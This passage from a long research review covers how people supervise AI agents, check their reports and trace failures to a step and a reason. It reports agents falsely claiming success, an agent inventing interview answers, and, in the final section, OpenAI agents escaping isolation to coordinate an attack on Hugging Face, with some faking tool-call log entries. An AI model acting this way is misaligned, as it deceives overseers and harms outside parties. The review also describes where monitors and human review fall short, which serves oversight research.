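| Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's judge | 26 of 63 (41%) | 7 of 36 (19%) | 0.19 | 56% |
| GPT-6 Astra with a plain request | 289 of 484 (60%) | 78 of 1,872 (4%) | 0.61 | 80% |
| FaithDetector | 421 of 484 (87%) | 42 of 1,872 (2%) | 0.86 | 93% |

FaithDetector's categories and procedure can explain only the difference between the last two rows. The rest of the gap could come from the task, the model or the ground truth. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's judge was given only the claims that simple rules couldn't match, along with a list of candidate actions. It was probably Claude Haiku 4.5, the small model they used elsewhere in the study. Their hand coding also allowed only yes or no for each claim. In an earlier round that allowed "partial", 77% of the judgments were "partial", so people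 also found many of the claims hard to classify. Yang and colleagues left out the claims they couldn't settle, which probably made their test easier.

The researchers' ground truth also depends on how much inference they allowed. In one report, the agent said that installing a package had created a file. The installation succeeded and normally creates that file, so the researchers accepted the claim, but FaithDetector flagged it because the agent hadn't checked that the file existed. A stricter rule would have counted the flag as correct and raised the share of unfaithful reports above 37%.

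The same team designed the categories, labelled the claims and built the detector, and it acknowledges that the labels and the detector may share errors. In an independent test, outsiders who hadn't seen the detector would label reports from a different collection, and all the checkers would judge the same claims. The test would also have to count alarms about statements the labellers hadn't listed, which Yang and colleagues' scores leave out. Where possible, the labellers should examine the actual result, for example by running the program, because a log can support a false claim.

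*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) tested whether five language models could tell when an agent had falsely claimed success. It checked their judgements against the actual results on two benchmarks, simulated customer service and tasks in everyday apps. On the customer service tasks, the models had at best a 65% chance of rating a false success as more suspicious than another run, where guessing would give 50%. They tended to trust a confident closing message. Simple detectors based on word frequencies reached 83% on the same measure, but they need training on labelled runs from each kind of work.

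Advani also found false reports outside coding. In the customer service settings where only the agent could act, it falsely claimed success in 45% to 48% of its failed runs. In a telecom setting where the customer could also act, the share was 3%, so the rate for one kind of work is a poor guide to the rate for another.

### Facts that reports don't convey

Measures of omission count actions, but a user may care more about facts, such as whether a fare is refundable. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, measured how many facts about the work a reader could learn from the agent's reports. They had agents investigate 37 real software problems, fix them, test the fixes and assess the remaining risks. After each stage, a model picked out facts from the full record and wrote questions about them. It then answered the questions twice, once from the reports so far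 and once from the full record.

It scored 52.0% with the reports and 92.7% with the full record. The agents scored 93.6% when the researchers asked them directly, so they had the information. In one run, an agent found that its fix could cause a server error for some users who had changed their password, but its reports didn't explain when this would happen.

The comparison favours the full record, because the questions came from it and many concern details that a supervisor may not need. But on the 125 questions that two models both rated as relevant to supervision, the report still scored 55% and the full record 91%. Nobody has checked with real supervisors which of these details would have changed a decision.

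Two people who examined a sample estimated that 55% and 59% of the gap, respectively, came from facts that the reports mentioned without enough detail. For example, one report mentioned a test with a stand-in program but didn't identify the two test scripts or explain what each did. Adding supporting details to a report improved the reader's score, but only mentioning a fact didn't.

Xu and colleagues also gave a model the full record and had it rewrite the reports at about the same length. On the stages they tested, this raised the reader's score from 67% to 75%. Telling the model which kinds of facts to include made no clear difference at that length. When they instead appended a longer summary covering the kinds of facts that reports usually lack, the score rose from about 51% to 69%, but this added about 5,700 characters to read.

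### Replies that users can't use

A report can be true and complete and still make no sense to the person who asked for the work. Jiang, Tan and colleagues studied this outside coding in *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents* (2026). Eight models worked on two research projects and two business projects for a scripted user, producing 480 replies. A reply failed if it didn't answer the request, was in the wrong language, or contained something the user couldn't interpret from what they had already seen.

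By this standard, 54% of the replies failed. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest failure rate, at 30%, and Claude Opus 5 had the highest, at 82%. Users were less likely to understand replies that followed more work. The failure rate was 70% when the agent had first gone through three or more rounds of tool calls, compared with 48% when it had made none.

Agents often used terms from their own notes. In 46% of failed replies, they pointed to material the user hadn't seen, such as a paper labelled "R07" in a search index. In 42%, they used names they had coined while working. Dana would have the same trouble with a message that said "Booked F3 and H2 as per the shortlist". In 28% of failed replies, agents didn't answer the request.

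A language model made these judgments by playing a user who hadn't seen the work. On 300 replies that five people also judged, it agreed with their majority 82% of the time (κ = 0.60), about as well as each person agreed with the other four. The model was sometimes stricter than the people and sometimes more lenient. It failed any reply in which it found an unexplained expression, but the majority passed 29% of those replies and failed 26% of the replies in which the model found none.

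Jiang and colleagues then had the models write the replies again at 256 points in the projects. Telling the models that the user had seen only the conversation reduced the failure rate only slightly, from 52% to 50%. When the researchers also specified what to include, the rate fell to 43%. The models were to answer the latest question first, then give the work done, the result, the next step and where to check the evidence, and to define every unfamiliar name.

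When a second model with access to the log rewrote the reply under the same requirements, the failure rate fell to 36%. Five people who didn't know which version they were reading also failed the rewritten replies less often than the originals (32% compared with 52%). A model that compared the replies with the log found fewer errors and omissions in the rewritten replies, 1.13 per reply compared with 1.41 before.

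## How people supervise agents and check their work

A user who doesn't want to rely on the agent's report can step in before an action, during the run or after it. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they supervise coding agents. The developers set limits before writing a request, worked on the plan with the agent, watched runs and reviewed results. The table applies these options, and approval of single actions, to Dana's trip.

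| Way of supervising | What it demands of Dana | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting limits in advance | Foreseeing what could go wrong | A payment that takes the total over €1,200, if the scaffold enforces the limit | A poor choice within the limit |
| Editing the plan | Reading a few lines before the work starts | A wrong reading of "the evening of the 11th" | Choices that come up later, such as a fare's conditions |
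| Approving an action | Being available, and knowing enough to judge | The non-refundable fare, if the request for approval mentions it | The cheaper flight that the agent didn't show her |
| Watching and interrupting | Attention throughout the run | A hotel search in the wrong part of town | Whatever happens while she looks away |
| Reviewing the result | Time, and access to the evidence | A wrong name on the ticket | Nothing in principle, but a review comes too late to stop a payment |

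In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) studied oversight outside software companies, with fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. According to a summary from the Social Science Research Council, they found that a supervisor needs to know what the agent can do, see what it is doing, control its behaviour, and be able to step in before a small error grows. Dana can control a payment with an approval button and still not know that the fare is non-refundable.

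### Approving actions

By default, Claude Code asks its user to approve each action. In Anthropic's usage study, people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among those with 750 sessions. Some of that increase may reflect which users stay, since people who dislike approving each action might be more likely to turn on automatic approval and keep using the product.

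When people do get a request, they usually say yes. The newsletter article Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* gives an approval rate of 93% for Claude Code. This doesn't show that people click without reading, because most of the actions may have been fine. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), which compares requests during a run with rules that users write beforehand, measures protection with two rates:

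overreach-blocking rate = overreaching actions blocked / all overreaching actions

required-completion rate = required actions carried out / all required actions

A user who approves every action blocks no overreach, but refusing every action to block all of it would mean no work gets done. The 93% figure doesn't separate the actions users should have refused from the rest, so it doesn't measure how often users block overreach or how often they refuse acceptable actions.

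Asking a user to review more actions can make a run less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited resource that runs down with each request. Suppose a run has 100 actions, two of them harmful. If the user has to review all 100 and is tired enough to notice only one harmful action in five, they stop 0.4 harmful actions on average. Now suppose the scaffold sends only the ten riskiest actions for review, and these include 90% of the harmful ones on average. If the user notices four in five of those, the average rises to 1.44. These numbers are made up, and reviewing fewer actions helps only if the scaffold is good at picking out the risky ones. An attacker could also hide a harmful request by flooding the user with others.

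Many products now sort actions by risk and approve the safe ones automatically, according to a blog post by Ou. Ou also describes users injecting code into Claude's desktop app to bypass its confirmations. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that designers decide explicitly how a person will oversee each kind of consequential action, such as a money transfer, a deletion or a message to an outsider.

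In Claude Code's auto mode, a model decides whether to allow an action instead of asking the user. Willison thinks this is better than constant requests, since people who have to click "OK" every few steps won't keep the agent safe. But he points out that auto mode would not have stopped the action in 11% of the cases he discusses. He worries less about accidental deletions than about attackers who hide instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads.

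### Watching and interrupting

Experienced users approve fewer actions but interrupt more. Anthropic found that people with about ten sessions interrupted Claude Code in 5% of turns, compared with around 9% for more experienced users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving every action to watching and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, but people who approve each action also have less need to interrupt because they can refuse it. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction.

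In 32% of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 5% because the user had changed the requirements. These figures rely on Claude's own classification and don't include problems that people missed while watching.

People also seem to supervise agents less on more complex tasks. Across Anthropic's customers, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

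In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people supervise web agents under four strategies, which differed in how much people delegated and how closely they engaged with the work. Problematic actions were less common under plan-based strategies, but these strategies didn't improve people's ability to correct such actions as much once they were visible. A pause button alone wasn't enough, because people also had to recognise that a risky moment needed their judgment.

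Watching an agent also keeps the user from doing much else. In the first study in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), eight of 12 participants wanted to leave the agent running and review its work later. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite a study of four software engineers whose engagement declined as a task went on. A sample of four is only weak evidence that attention fades, and engaging less might be sensible if the later steps matter less.

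### Reviewing a finished run

The participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study all worked at a large technology company and knew about agents. They used Magentic-UI, which shows the agent's plan, a description of each action, summaries and screenshots. Each person ran three tasks at once. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults, 1 of 9 attempts to put a Hawaiian pizza in an online cart went wrong, as did 5 of 10 attempts to list a website's tuna appetizers and 10 of 12 attempts to calculate what a family would save with annual aquarium passes.

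In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none worked out the right answer. In the failed pizza order, the log listed three items as added, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two. People found the traces wordy and repetitive, and several checked only the final answer unless it looked odd.

The researchers then made three shorter displays by hand and had 12 people, eight of them from the first study, judge finished answers. People correctly judged 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They took longest with the list, at nearly nine minutes per answer compared with six and a half for the others. Each display came with different questions, so the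 list may have had easier ones.

People who accepted wrong answers often wrote that they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable. But a reasonable series of steps can still include a misread price, and a flowchart makes the steps more prominent than the price.

For the last study, the researchers combined the list with the full trace and linked each requirement to the evidence for it. Twelve new people each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers were wrong. The counts below are calculated from the published averages.

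| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when people caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when people accepted a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People missed as many errors with the new interface as without it, and their accuracy rose slightly only because they rejected fewer right answers. They caught errors faster with the interface, but were also more confident when they missed one. The study had only 12 participants, so the time saving could be due to chance, and the interval for the rise in confidence barely excludes zero. Participants could also use a browser, and many redid the task themselves, which may have hidden a benefit that the interface would have for people in a hurry.

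One likely reason for the extra confidence is that the new interface relied on the agent's own account of what it had done. If the agent wrongly reported in the trace that it had met a requirement, the interface showed a green tick. Organising the account more clearly helps readers find things in it, but they need evidence from another source to catch a false statement.

### Tests that can't expose the mistake

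Developers can get such evidence by running the program, but they don't always run it in a way that reveals the mistake. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw agents on tasks with planted defects. They ran tests and inspected outputs but didn't run the test that would have exposed a silent defect. Sometimes they produced useful evidence and misread it. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied a lot.

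Some developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. The interviewers describe the developers' aim as "efficient, not perfect" oversight, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich summarise the practice as spot checks and rules of thumb instead of full review. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, like the interviewers, and almost all used agents several times a week. Less experienced users probably have more trouble overseeing agents, as the interviewers suggest. Interviews can't establish how often relying on passing tests lets a defect through.

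Users can reasonably rely on tests that someone wrote before the agent started. If the agent wrote both the code and the tests, the same misunderstanding can affect both. Tang and colleagues found an agent that had added a test expecting the wrong year, and code with the same wrong year would have passed it.

### When agents produce more than people can review

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a set of proposed code changes, which colleagues usually review before merging. The company reached the goal after ten months. By then the total number of pull requests had grown 3.1 times but the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times, so each reviewer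 had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests | At first | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |

The total grew so much that human review increased even though its share fell. The shares imply that people commented on roughly 1.7 times as many pull requests as before, while the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The typical pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so the load increased by more than the number of pull requests did.

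The share of changes that developers later had to undo didn't rise. AI reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, or human review may never have prevented many of these reversals. The code may also have suffered in ways that reversals don't capture, such as becoming harder to maintain. He et al. rule out only a sudden drop in quality. A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read it and found nothing to add. The company gave its developers unlimited AI tools, so other companies may see a smaller shift.

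A wider sample also shows less review where people rely more on agents. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI projects from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. For developers who run fleets of agents, the rate was below 30%. But those developers' rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before they had such tools, so agents can't explain the whole gap.

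Code reviewers increasingly use AI to manage their workload. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed developers and found that 79% had used AI to understand a pull request or guide their review, and 25% had used it to decide which changes needed their attention. This saves reading time, but the reviewer then relies on one model's description of another model's work.

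### Which checks are worth the time

Reading the log of Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's median session (59 actions) takes about 20 minutes at 20 seconds per action, while reading its four-claim report takes about one minute. Suppose one session in ten contains a mistake that would later waste an hour, and a full reading of the log catches it 60% of the time. Reading the log would then save an average of 3.6 minutes per session, much less than the 20 minutes it takes. It would save more time than it takes if the mistake wasted a full working day.

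Random spot checks are better for finding mistakes an agent repeats than for approving a single piece of work. Reading six of the 59 actions takes two minutes and has about a 10% chance of including the one that went wrong. If the agent makes the same kind of mistake in every session, though, reading six actions in each of ten sessions gives about a 66% chance of seeing it at least once.

Users get much more from the same reading time if they choose what to read. Irreversible actions should come first because they are rare and can cause large losses. In the same coding data, 1,148 of 355,942 actions (0.3%) matched patterns for commands such as deleting a folder and its contents. That is about one for every five sessions, so checking them all would take an average of four seconds per session. However, the user has to see these actions before they run, and the patterns don't cover emails or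 payments.

A user can read a list of changed files in seconds and see whether the agent changed any files outside the job. The list doesn't show whether the changes work, or what the agent did to a database or an outside service. Running existing tests takes the user little effort and can show whether the changes work, as long as the tests would fail if the work were wrong.

The user's next few minutes are best spent checking claims of success that no action has verified. For each important claim, the user can look for a result in the log that would have been different if the claim were false. In Yang and colleagues' database case, the user could have listed the tables in less time than it took to argue with the agent. Assumptions are worth checking in the same way, and *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) tests whether monitoring software can find important assumptions that an agent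 never showed its user.

None of these studies compares the checks directly, and the best order depends on the work. Dana's most valuable check is to open the fare's conditions before she answers at step 5. This takes a minute, and reviewing the work after the agent has paid won't get the €385 back.

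## How a failure is traced to a step and an action to its reason

A review can show Dana that her ticket is wrong. To prevent the same mistake on her next trip, someone has to find out which step went wrong and why the agent acted as it did. Both require records kept while the agent was working.

### What an audit needs on record

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) considers who outside the agent could keep such records. The deployer, the company that runs the agent and offers it to users, can see all of the agent's inputs and outputs. A tool provider, such as an airline, sees only the requests that reach its service. The airline's records would show that the agent paid €385 at a certain time, but not that Dana had told it to wait. The table applies the paper's proposal to her trip and adds what an investigator would need to repeat the run.

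| Question | Record needed | Who can keep it |
|---|---|---|
| What did Dana ask for and approve? | Her messages and approvals, with times | Deployer |
| What could the agent read when it chose the flight? | The full context at that step, including any summary from compaction | Deployer |
| What did the agent do? | Each tool call and its result | Deployer; each tool provider for its own service |
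| What did it leave behind? | The bookings themselves | Airline and hotel |
| Which agent sent a request? | An identifier attached to the request | Deployer attaches it, tool provider stores it |
| Could someone repeat the run? | Model version, settings, tools and permissions | Deployer |

Separate records can expose errors in each other. If the deployer's log shows a successful payment and the airline has no record of it, one of them is wrong. The identifier lets an investigator match entries across the two records, and it can also point to a description of the agent's tools, its goals and the people responsible for it.

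Detailed logs also reduce the user's privacy, since a record of everything Dana's agent does is close to a record of everything Dana does. Some deployers therefore promise business customers that they won't keep logs. In 2024 Google still kept them for 72 hours under its version of this promise, which wouldn't help someone who discovers a wrong booking at the airport weeks later. Chan and colleagues suggest keeping more detail where the agent can do more harm, and limiting who can see the logs. They didn't test any of these measures. Someone who runs an open model on their own computer also has no deployer to keep the records.

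In *When Only the Final Text Survives*, Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026) consider how to investigate without a log. When people paste an agent's text into a report or an email, the text loses its connection to the run. If several agents wrote it, nobody can tell which agent wrote which part. The paper proposes giving each agent a secret key that slightly shifts its choice of words. An auditor who holds all the keys moves a window along the text, measures how well each key fits, and marks a change of author where a different key starts to fit best. Nian and colleagues report that this works even on transcripts without names or reliable boundaries between messages.

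The method works only on text from agents that used their keys when writing it. It recovers which agent wrote each passage, but not the tool calls, the results that the agent ignored or the instructions it was following. One agent wrote all of Dana's final message, so she would learn almost nothing from the method.

### The decisive step

When the log does survive, the usual aim is to find the decisive step. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, call a mistake decisive if correcting it would turn the failed run into a success. If several mistakes pass this test, they choose the earliest:

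decisive step = the smallest t for which the run fails as it was but succeeds with step t corrected

Suppose Dana's agent misreads the conference website at step 2 and notes that the last session ends at 14:00 instead of 16:00. At step 3 it picks a return flight that leaves at 16:30, which is too early, and at step 6 it spends Dana's money on it. Step 2 is the decisive step, because the agent would have picked a later flight if it had noted the right time.

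The formal definition keeps everything before the corrected step and adjusts everything after it "to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this definition makes even a harmless slip decisive. If the agent had first mistyped the website's address and then fixed it, an investigator could correct the typo, make every later step go right, and get a successful trip. People who label failures avoid this by judging which mistakes were serious. A stricter test corrects one step and lets the agent continue on its own. Correcting the typo then makes no difference, because the agent still misreads the session time.

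### How many reruns it takes

An agent that continues on its own may do something different each time, so one successful rerun proves little. The investigator needs to estimate a difference between two rates:

effect of a correction = success rate with step t corrected − success rate with step t left as it was

Both sets of reruns have to start from the same point in the run. Without the second set, successes that came only from trying again would look like effects of the correction.

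Suppose the agent succeeds in 2 of 10 reruns without the correction and in 6 of 10 with it. The estimated effect is 40 percentage points, but the 95% interval includes zero, running from about −2 to 67. If the correction made no difference and the eight successes fell at random among the 20 reruns, at least six would land in the corrected group about one time in 12. An investigator could reasonably suspect the corrected step but shouldn't be sure. With 30 reruns of each kind and the same success rates, the probability of so large an advantage arising by chance would drop to about one in 600.

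Finding a faulty step through reruns takes many runs when nobody knows which step to test. The median coding session in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's data had 59 actions, so testing each with 20 reruns would take 1,180 runs. A few harmless actions would probably seem to decide the outcome by chance. It makes more sense to identify a few likely actions with a method that takes less computation, then use reruns to test only those.

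### Failures with several causes

Some failures have no single decisive step. Suppose the agent also tends to book the hotel for June instead of May. Correcting only the flight or only the hotel still leaves Dana with a failed trip, so an investigator who tests one step at a time finds neither error. Testing two steps at a time means checking up to 1,711 pairs in a run of 59 actions.

In other failures, correcting either of two mistakes would have been enough. For example, one agent might misread the session time, and a second agent, whose job is to check, might approve the flight. Under the rule of choosing the earliest mistake, the first agent always gets the blame. But the company might do better to improve the checker, which could catch other mistakes too.

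In *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026), three people marked every mistake in 50 failed runs and found 381, or 7.6 per run. Only one mistake in each run counted as critical. Agents later repaired 62% of the others, and 7% stayed unrepaired but had no effect. The remaining 31%, about two per run, persisted to the end and make it hard to attribute a failure to a single mistake.

### The first benchmark

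Who&When, the data set that Zhang, Yin and colleagues built to test automatic failure attribution, contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems, in which several agents with separate roles work on one task. An algorithm designed 126 of the systems, and people designed the other, Magentic-One. The tasks came from GAIA and AssistantBench, two sets of realistic questions.

Three experts labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run. This took 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per run, and each expert was unsure of 15% to 30% of their first labels. They discussed the doubtful cases until all three agreed.

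The researchers then had language models do the same job in three ways: reading the whole log at once, reading it step by step and stopping at the first mistake they judged decisive, and repeatedly choosing which half of the log contained the mistake. Halving needs few decisions, but one wrong decision rules out the right step. A 64-step log takes six decisions, so a model with 80% accuracy per decision would find the right step only 26% of the time.

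The best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the agent responsible for a failure and 14.2% for finding the decisive step. On Magentic-One's longer logs, no method found more than 8.8% of the decisive steps. Newer models and methods have done much better.

### Newer ways to find the step

Asking a model to read the whole log is still a strong method. Qi and colleagues tried it with seven newer models on seven sets of failures, and the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found the exact step in 31% of cases on average. Their own system, TrajDebug, lists mistakes and quotes the log to prove each one. It then checks whether the agent later repaired each mistake and whether the mistake had a lasting effect, and chooses among those that still matter. This raised the average only to 34%. TrajDebug helped most on long coding runs, where it found 21 of 86 steps, compared with 15 for the best single model. On Magentic-One's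 logs, it did worse than asking Claude Opus 4.6 directly.

Readers of a log easily focus on the consequences of a mistake rather than the mistake itself. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a web agent that clicks the wrong link at step 12 and lands on an irrelevant page. The agent's later attempts to recover look much worse than the click. *SearchAuditor* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tries to counter this by having a model examine the log as a whole, backwards from requirements that the answer fails to support, and forwards along a timeline. A final judgment compares the three resulting reports with the evidence and can favor one report even when the other two agree against it.

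Another approach checks each step against rules. AgentRx, a system that several of these studies use for comparison, derives rules from the tools' specifications and the log, then asks a model to judge the violations. A rule might require a hotel's check-out date to come after its check-in date. Anyone can verify such a violation, but Dana's 16:30 flight breaks no rule of the booking tool. In tests by Qi and colleagues, who built a rival system, AgentRx found 36% of decisive steps in customer service and 6% in coding, and all seven models did better on both when asked directly to find the step.

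Another way to get evidence about a failure is to run the agent again. FAMAS, an earlier system, repeats the task and looks for actions that are more typical of failed runs than of successful ones. Liang and colleagues resumed failed web-search runs with instructions for fixing the mistake their system had found, and 17.4% of the failed runs by one model, Kimi K2.6, then succeeded. Some of those runs might have succeeded on a second try without the instructions.

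Replay also requires the outside world to be as it was during the original run. But a seat that has been sold is no longer available, and web searches return different results from one month to the next. A travel company could replay Dana's run against the original search results only if someone had saved them.

### Detectors trained on past runs

A detector can learn what ordinary steps look like and flag steps that differ. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes DuoTrace, which learns this from successful runs. It picks out the most unusual 20% of steps in a failed run and passes them, with the steps directly before and after them in the chain of calls, to a judge model, which tries to identify the decisive step. On Who&When, this improved all six judges tested, and the best one found 50.0% of decisive steps, up from 41.9%. But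 an unusual step can be a good one, and if the detector leaves out the decisive step, the judge probably can't find it.

Failed runs are also useful for training, even when nobody has labelled the mistakes in them. SOAP, the system from Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues, relies on the fact that most steps in a failed run are still fine. It gives each step a score for how poorly it fits the common patterns, as measured inside a small open model. It then passes suspicion back from later steps to the earlier ones they drew on:

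new score of a step = its own score + γ × average score of the later steps that drew on it

The average gives more weight to later steps that drew more heavily on the earlier one, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much suspicion passes back. So the wrong click at step 12 can get a high score because of the trouble that followed. On Magentic-One's logs, SOAP found 34% of decisive steps (10 of 29 test runs), compared with 22% (about six) for the next best method. SOAP isn't entirely free of labels, since the researchers used some labelled runs to choose its settings.

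### Long logs and planted mistakes

In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on labelled failures to rank the log record containing the decisive mistake above the other records from the same run. The detector uses little more than the words and letter sequences in each record. It found 91% of the mistakes that researchers had planted, but 27% of those in TraceElephant, a set of failures that arose naturally.

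The table puts these figures beside other strong results. The studies differ in their methods and labels, so small differences mean little.

| Failures | How they arose | Average length | Method | Exact step found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When Pro | Planted | 6 records | RecordRoute | 91% |
| Who&When, automatically designed teams | Naturally | 9 steps | DuoTrace with its best judge | 59% |
| TraceElephant | Naturally | 27 steps | RecordRoute | 27% |
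| Customer service (τ²-bench) | Naturally | 29 steps | TrajDebug | 53% |
| Who&When, Magentic-One | Naturally | 52 steps | FAMAS | 41% |
| Web research (SearchAuditBench) | Naturally | 73 messages | SearchAuditor with GPT-5.5 | 45% |
| Coding (SWE-bench Pro) | Naturally | 120 steps | TrajDebug | 24% |

The gap between 91% and 27% overstates how much easier planted mistakes are to find. Guessing at random would be right about one time in six on the planted set and one in 27 on TraceElephant. The detector also had 6,257 planted failures to learn from and only 218 natural ones. The second row is a fairer comparison because those logs are almost as short as the planted ones. The result there is still only 59%, so planted mistakes probably are easier to find. An inserted mistake may be worded differently from its surroundings, which would help a detector that looks at wording. A company that tests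 its diagnostic tool only on planted mistakes is likely to overestimate the tool's accuracy.

Accuracy also depends on the length of the run, and the kind of work seems to matter about as much. When Qi and colleagues asked the seven models directly, average accuracy was 46% on customer service runs of about 29 steps and 14% on coding runs of about 120. But it was only 30% on GAIA runs of about 29 steps, and 13% on household tasks of 60 steps, no better than on the much longer coding runs.

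Human labels limit these scores as well. Three people labelled each customer service and coding failure, and they agreed on the decisive step almost perfectly for customer service (κ = 0.91) but less for coding (κ = 0.67). In the web-research set, a language model suggested where the mistake probably was and one person decided, so the labels may favour mistakes that models find easily. Liang and colleagues also left out failures whose cause nobody could identify from the log.

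In 59% of cases, SearchAuditor's answer fell within the range of steps that annotators considered acceptable. An answer in that range is often close enough to the exact step for a developer to start reading there. But about two in five answers fall outside the range, so developers still need to check an answer before changing the system based on it.

### Why the agent chose that action

Finding the step doesn't explain why the agent took it. Dana's agent might have picked the €385 flight because of its arrival time, because it came first in the list, or because an old note said she likes the airline. Reading the model's written reasoning, rerunning the agent with one input changed, and estimating which parts of the context influenced the choice can each help tell these reasons apart.

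The written reasoning is the quickest to read. If the model wrote "lands at 15:10, well before the evening" before choosing, that is better evidence than an explanation it gives after Dana complains. But reasoning shows what the model considered, not necessarily why it made its choice. The model could have written that sentence and still chosen the flight because it came first. Reasoning can also be false, as it was when the agent in Transluce's example invented interview answers. In September 2026, OpenAI said that its newest model's reasoning is harder to monitor.

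An investigator can test an explanation directly by rerunning the step with only one thing changed. For example, they can move the €385 flight to the bottom of the list and run step 3 many times. If the agent still picks that flight nine times in ten, its position probably wasn't the reason. By the same arithmetic as before, a few reruns can detect only large effects.

Reruns can also fail to reveal a real reason when the context contains it twice. If Dana's rule about payment appears both in her message and in a summary, removing only one copy may not change the agent's action even though the agent relies on the rule, so the investigator has to remove both. Deleting text can also leave a context that makes little sense, so it is often better to change a value, such as an arrival time from 15:10 to 22:40.

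Attribution methods estimate which parts of the context an action came from, and some do this without rerunning the agent. Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, point out that one action can have several sources. When a customer service agent cancels a reservation, the airline's policy and the customer's confirmation explain why it cancelled, while the customer's first request explains where it got the reservation number. Their method therefore takes both an action and a question about it as input.

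A small open model reads the log and compares the real action with an alternative that lacks the part in question, such as going ahead without a reservation number. The method measures how strongly each piece of context affects the model's preference between the two, and gives extra weight to pieces related to the question. This takes three passes through the model, compared with about 41 when leaving out one piece of context at a time.

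On 1,041 test questions, a system that combined three small models, with another model to settle disagreements, named the right source 64.5% of the time. The best large commercial model reached 60.4% by reading the log. On their own, two of the small models did much better with the new method than with leaving pieces out (57% versus 32%, and 54% versus 34%), but the third did worse (38% versus 45%).

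These scores measure how well a method finds the source that a careful reader of the log would name, so they don't show which method is best at finding an agent's real reasons. Liu and colleagues say that they trace this visible basis and not the computation inside the acting model. An agent might cancel because the customer was insistent, for example, while a reader would trace the cancellation to the policy. The method is therefore better suited to finding where a number came from than to establishing a motive. Reasoning and attribution can suggest motives, but reruns are the best way to test them.

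### Tracing motives in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI agents working on cybersecurity test tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is an unusually detailed attempt to work out why. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack.

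The investigators had more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Selecting transcripts this way could make the agents look more single-minded than they were. After METR pointed out the limits of this set, OpenAI supplied a broader one, selected by whether an agent had used the message board.

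To check how complete the records were, METR took 100 random messages and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its data were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Because many transcripts had gaps, METR estimated that they contained a little over 90% of that activity.

Some agents found a way to make the log show one tool call while a different one ran. METR found such false entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All the entries it found were small, obvious tests, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones. Chan and colleagues propose separate records from tool providers, which could help expose false entries.

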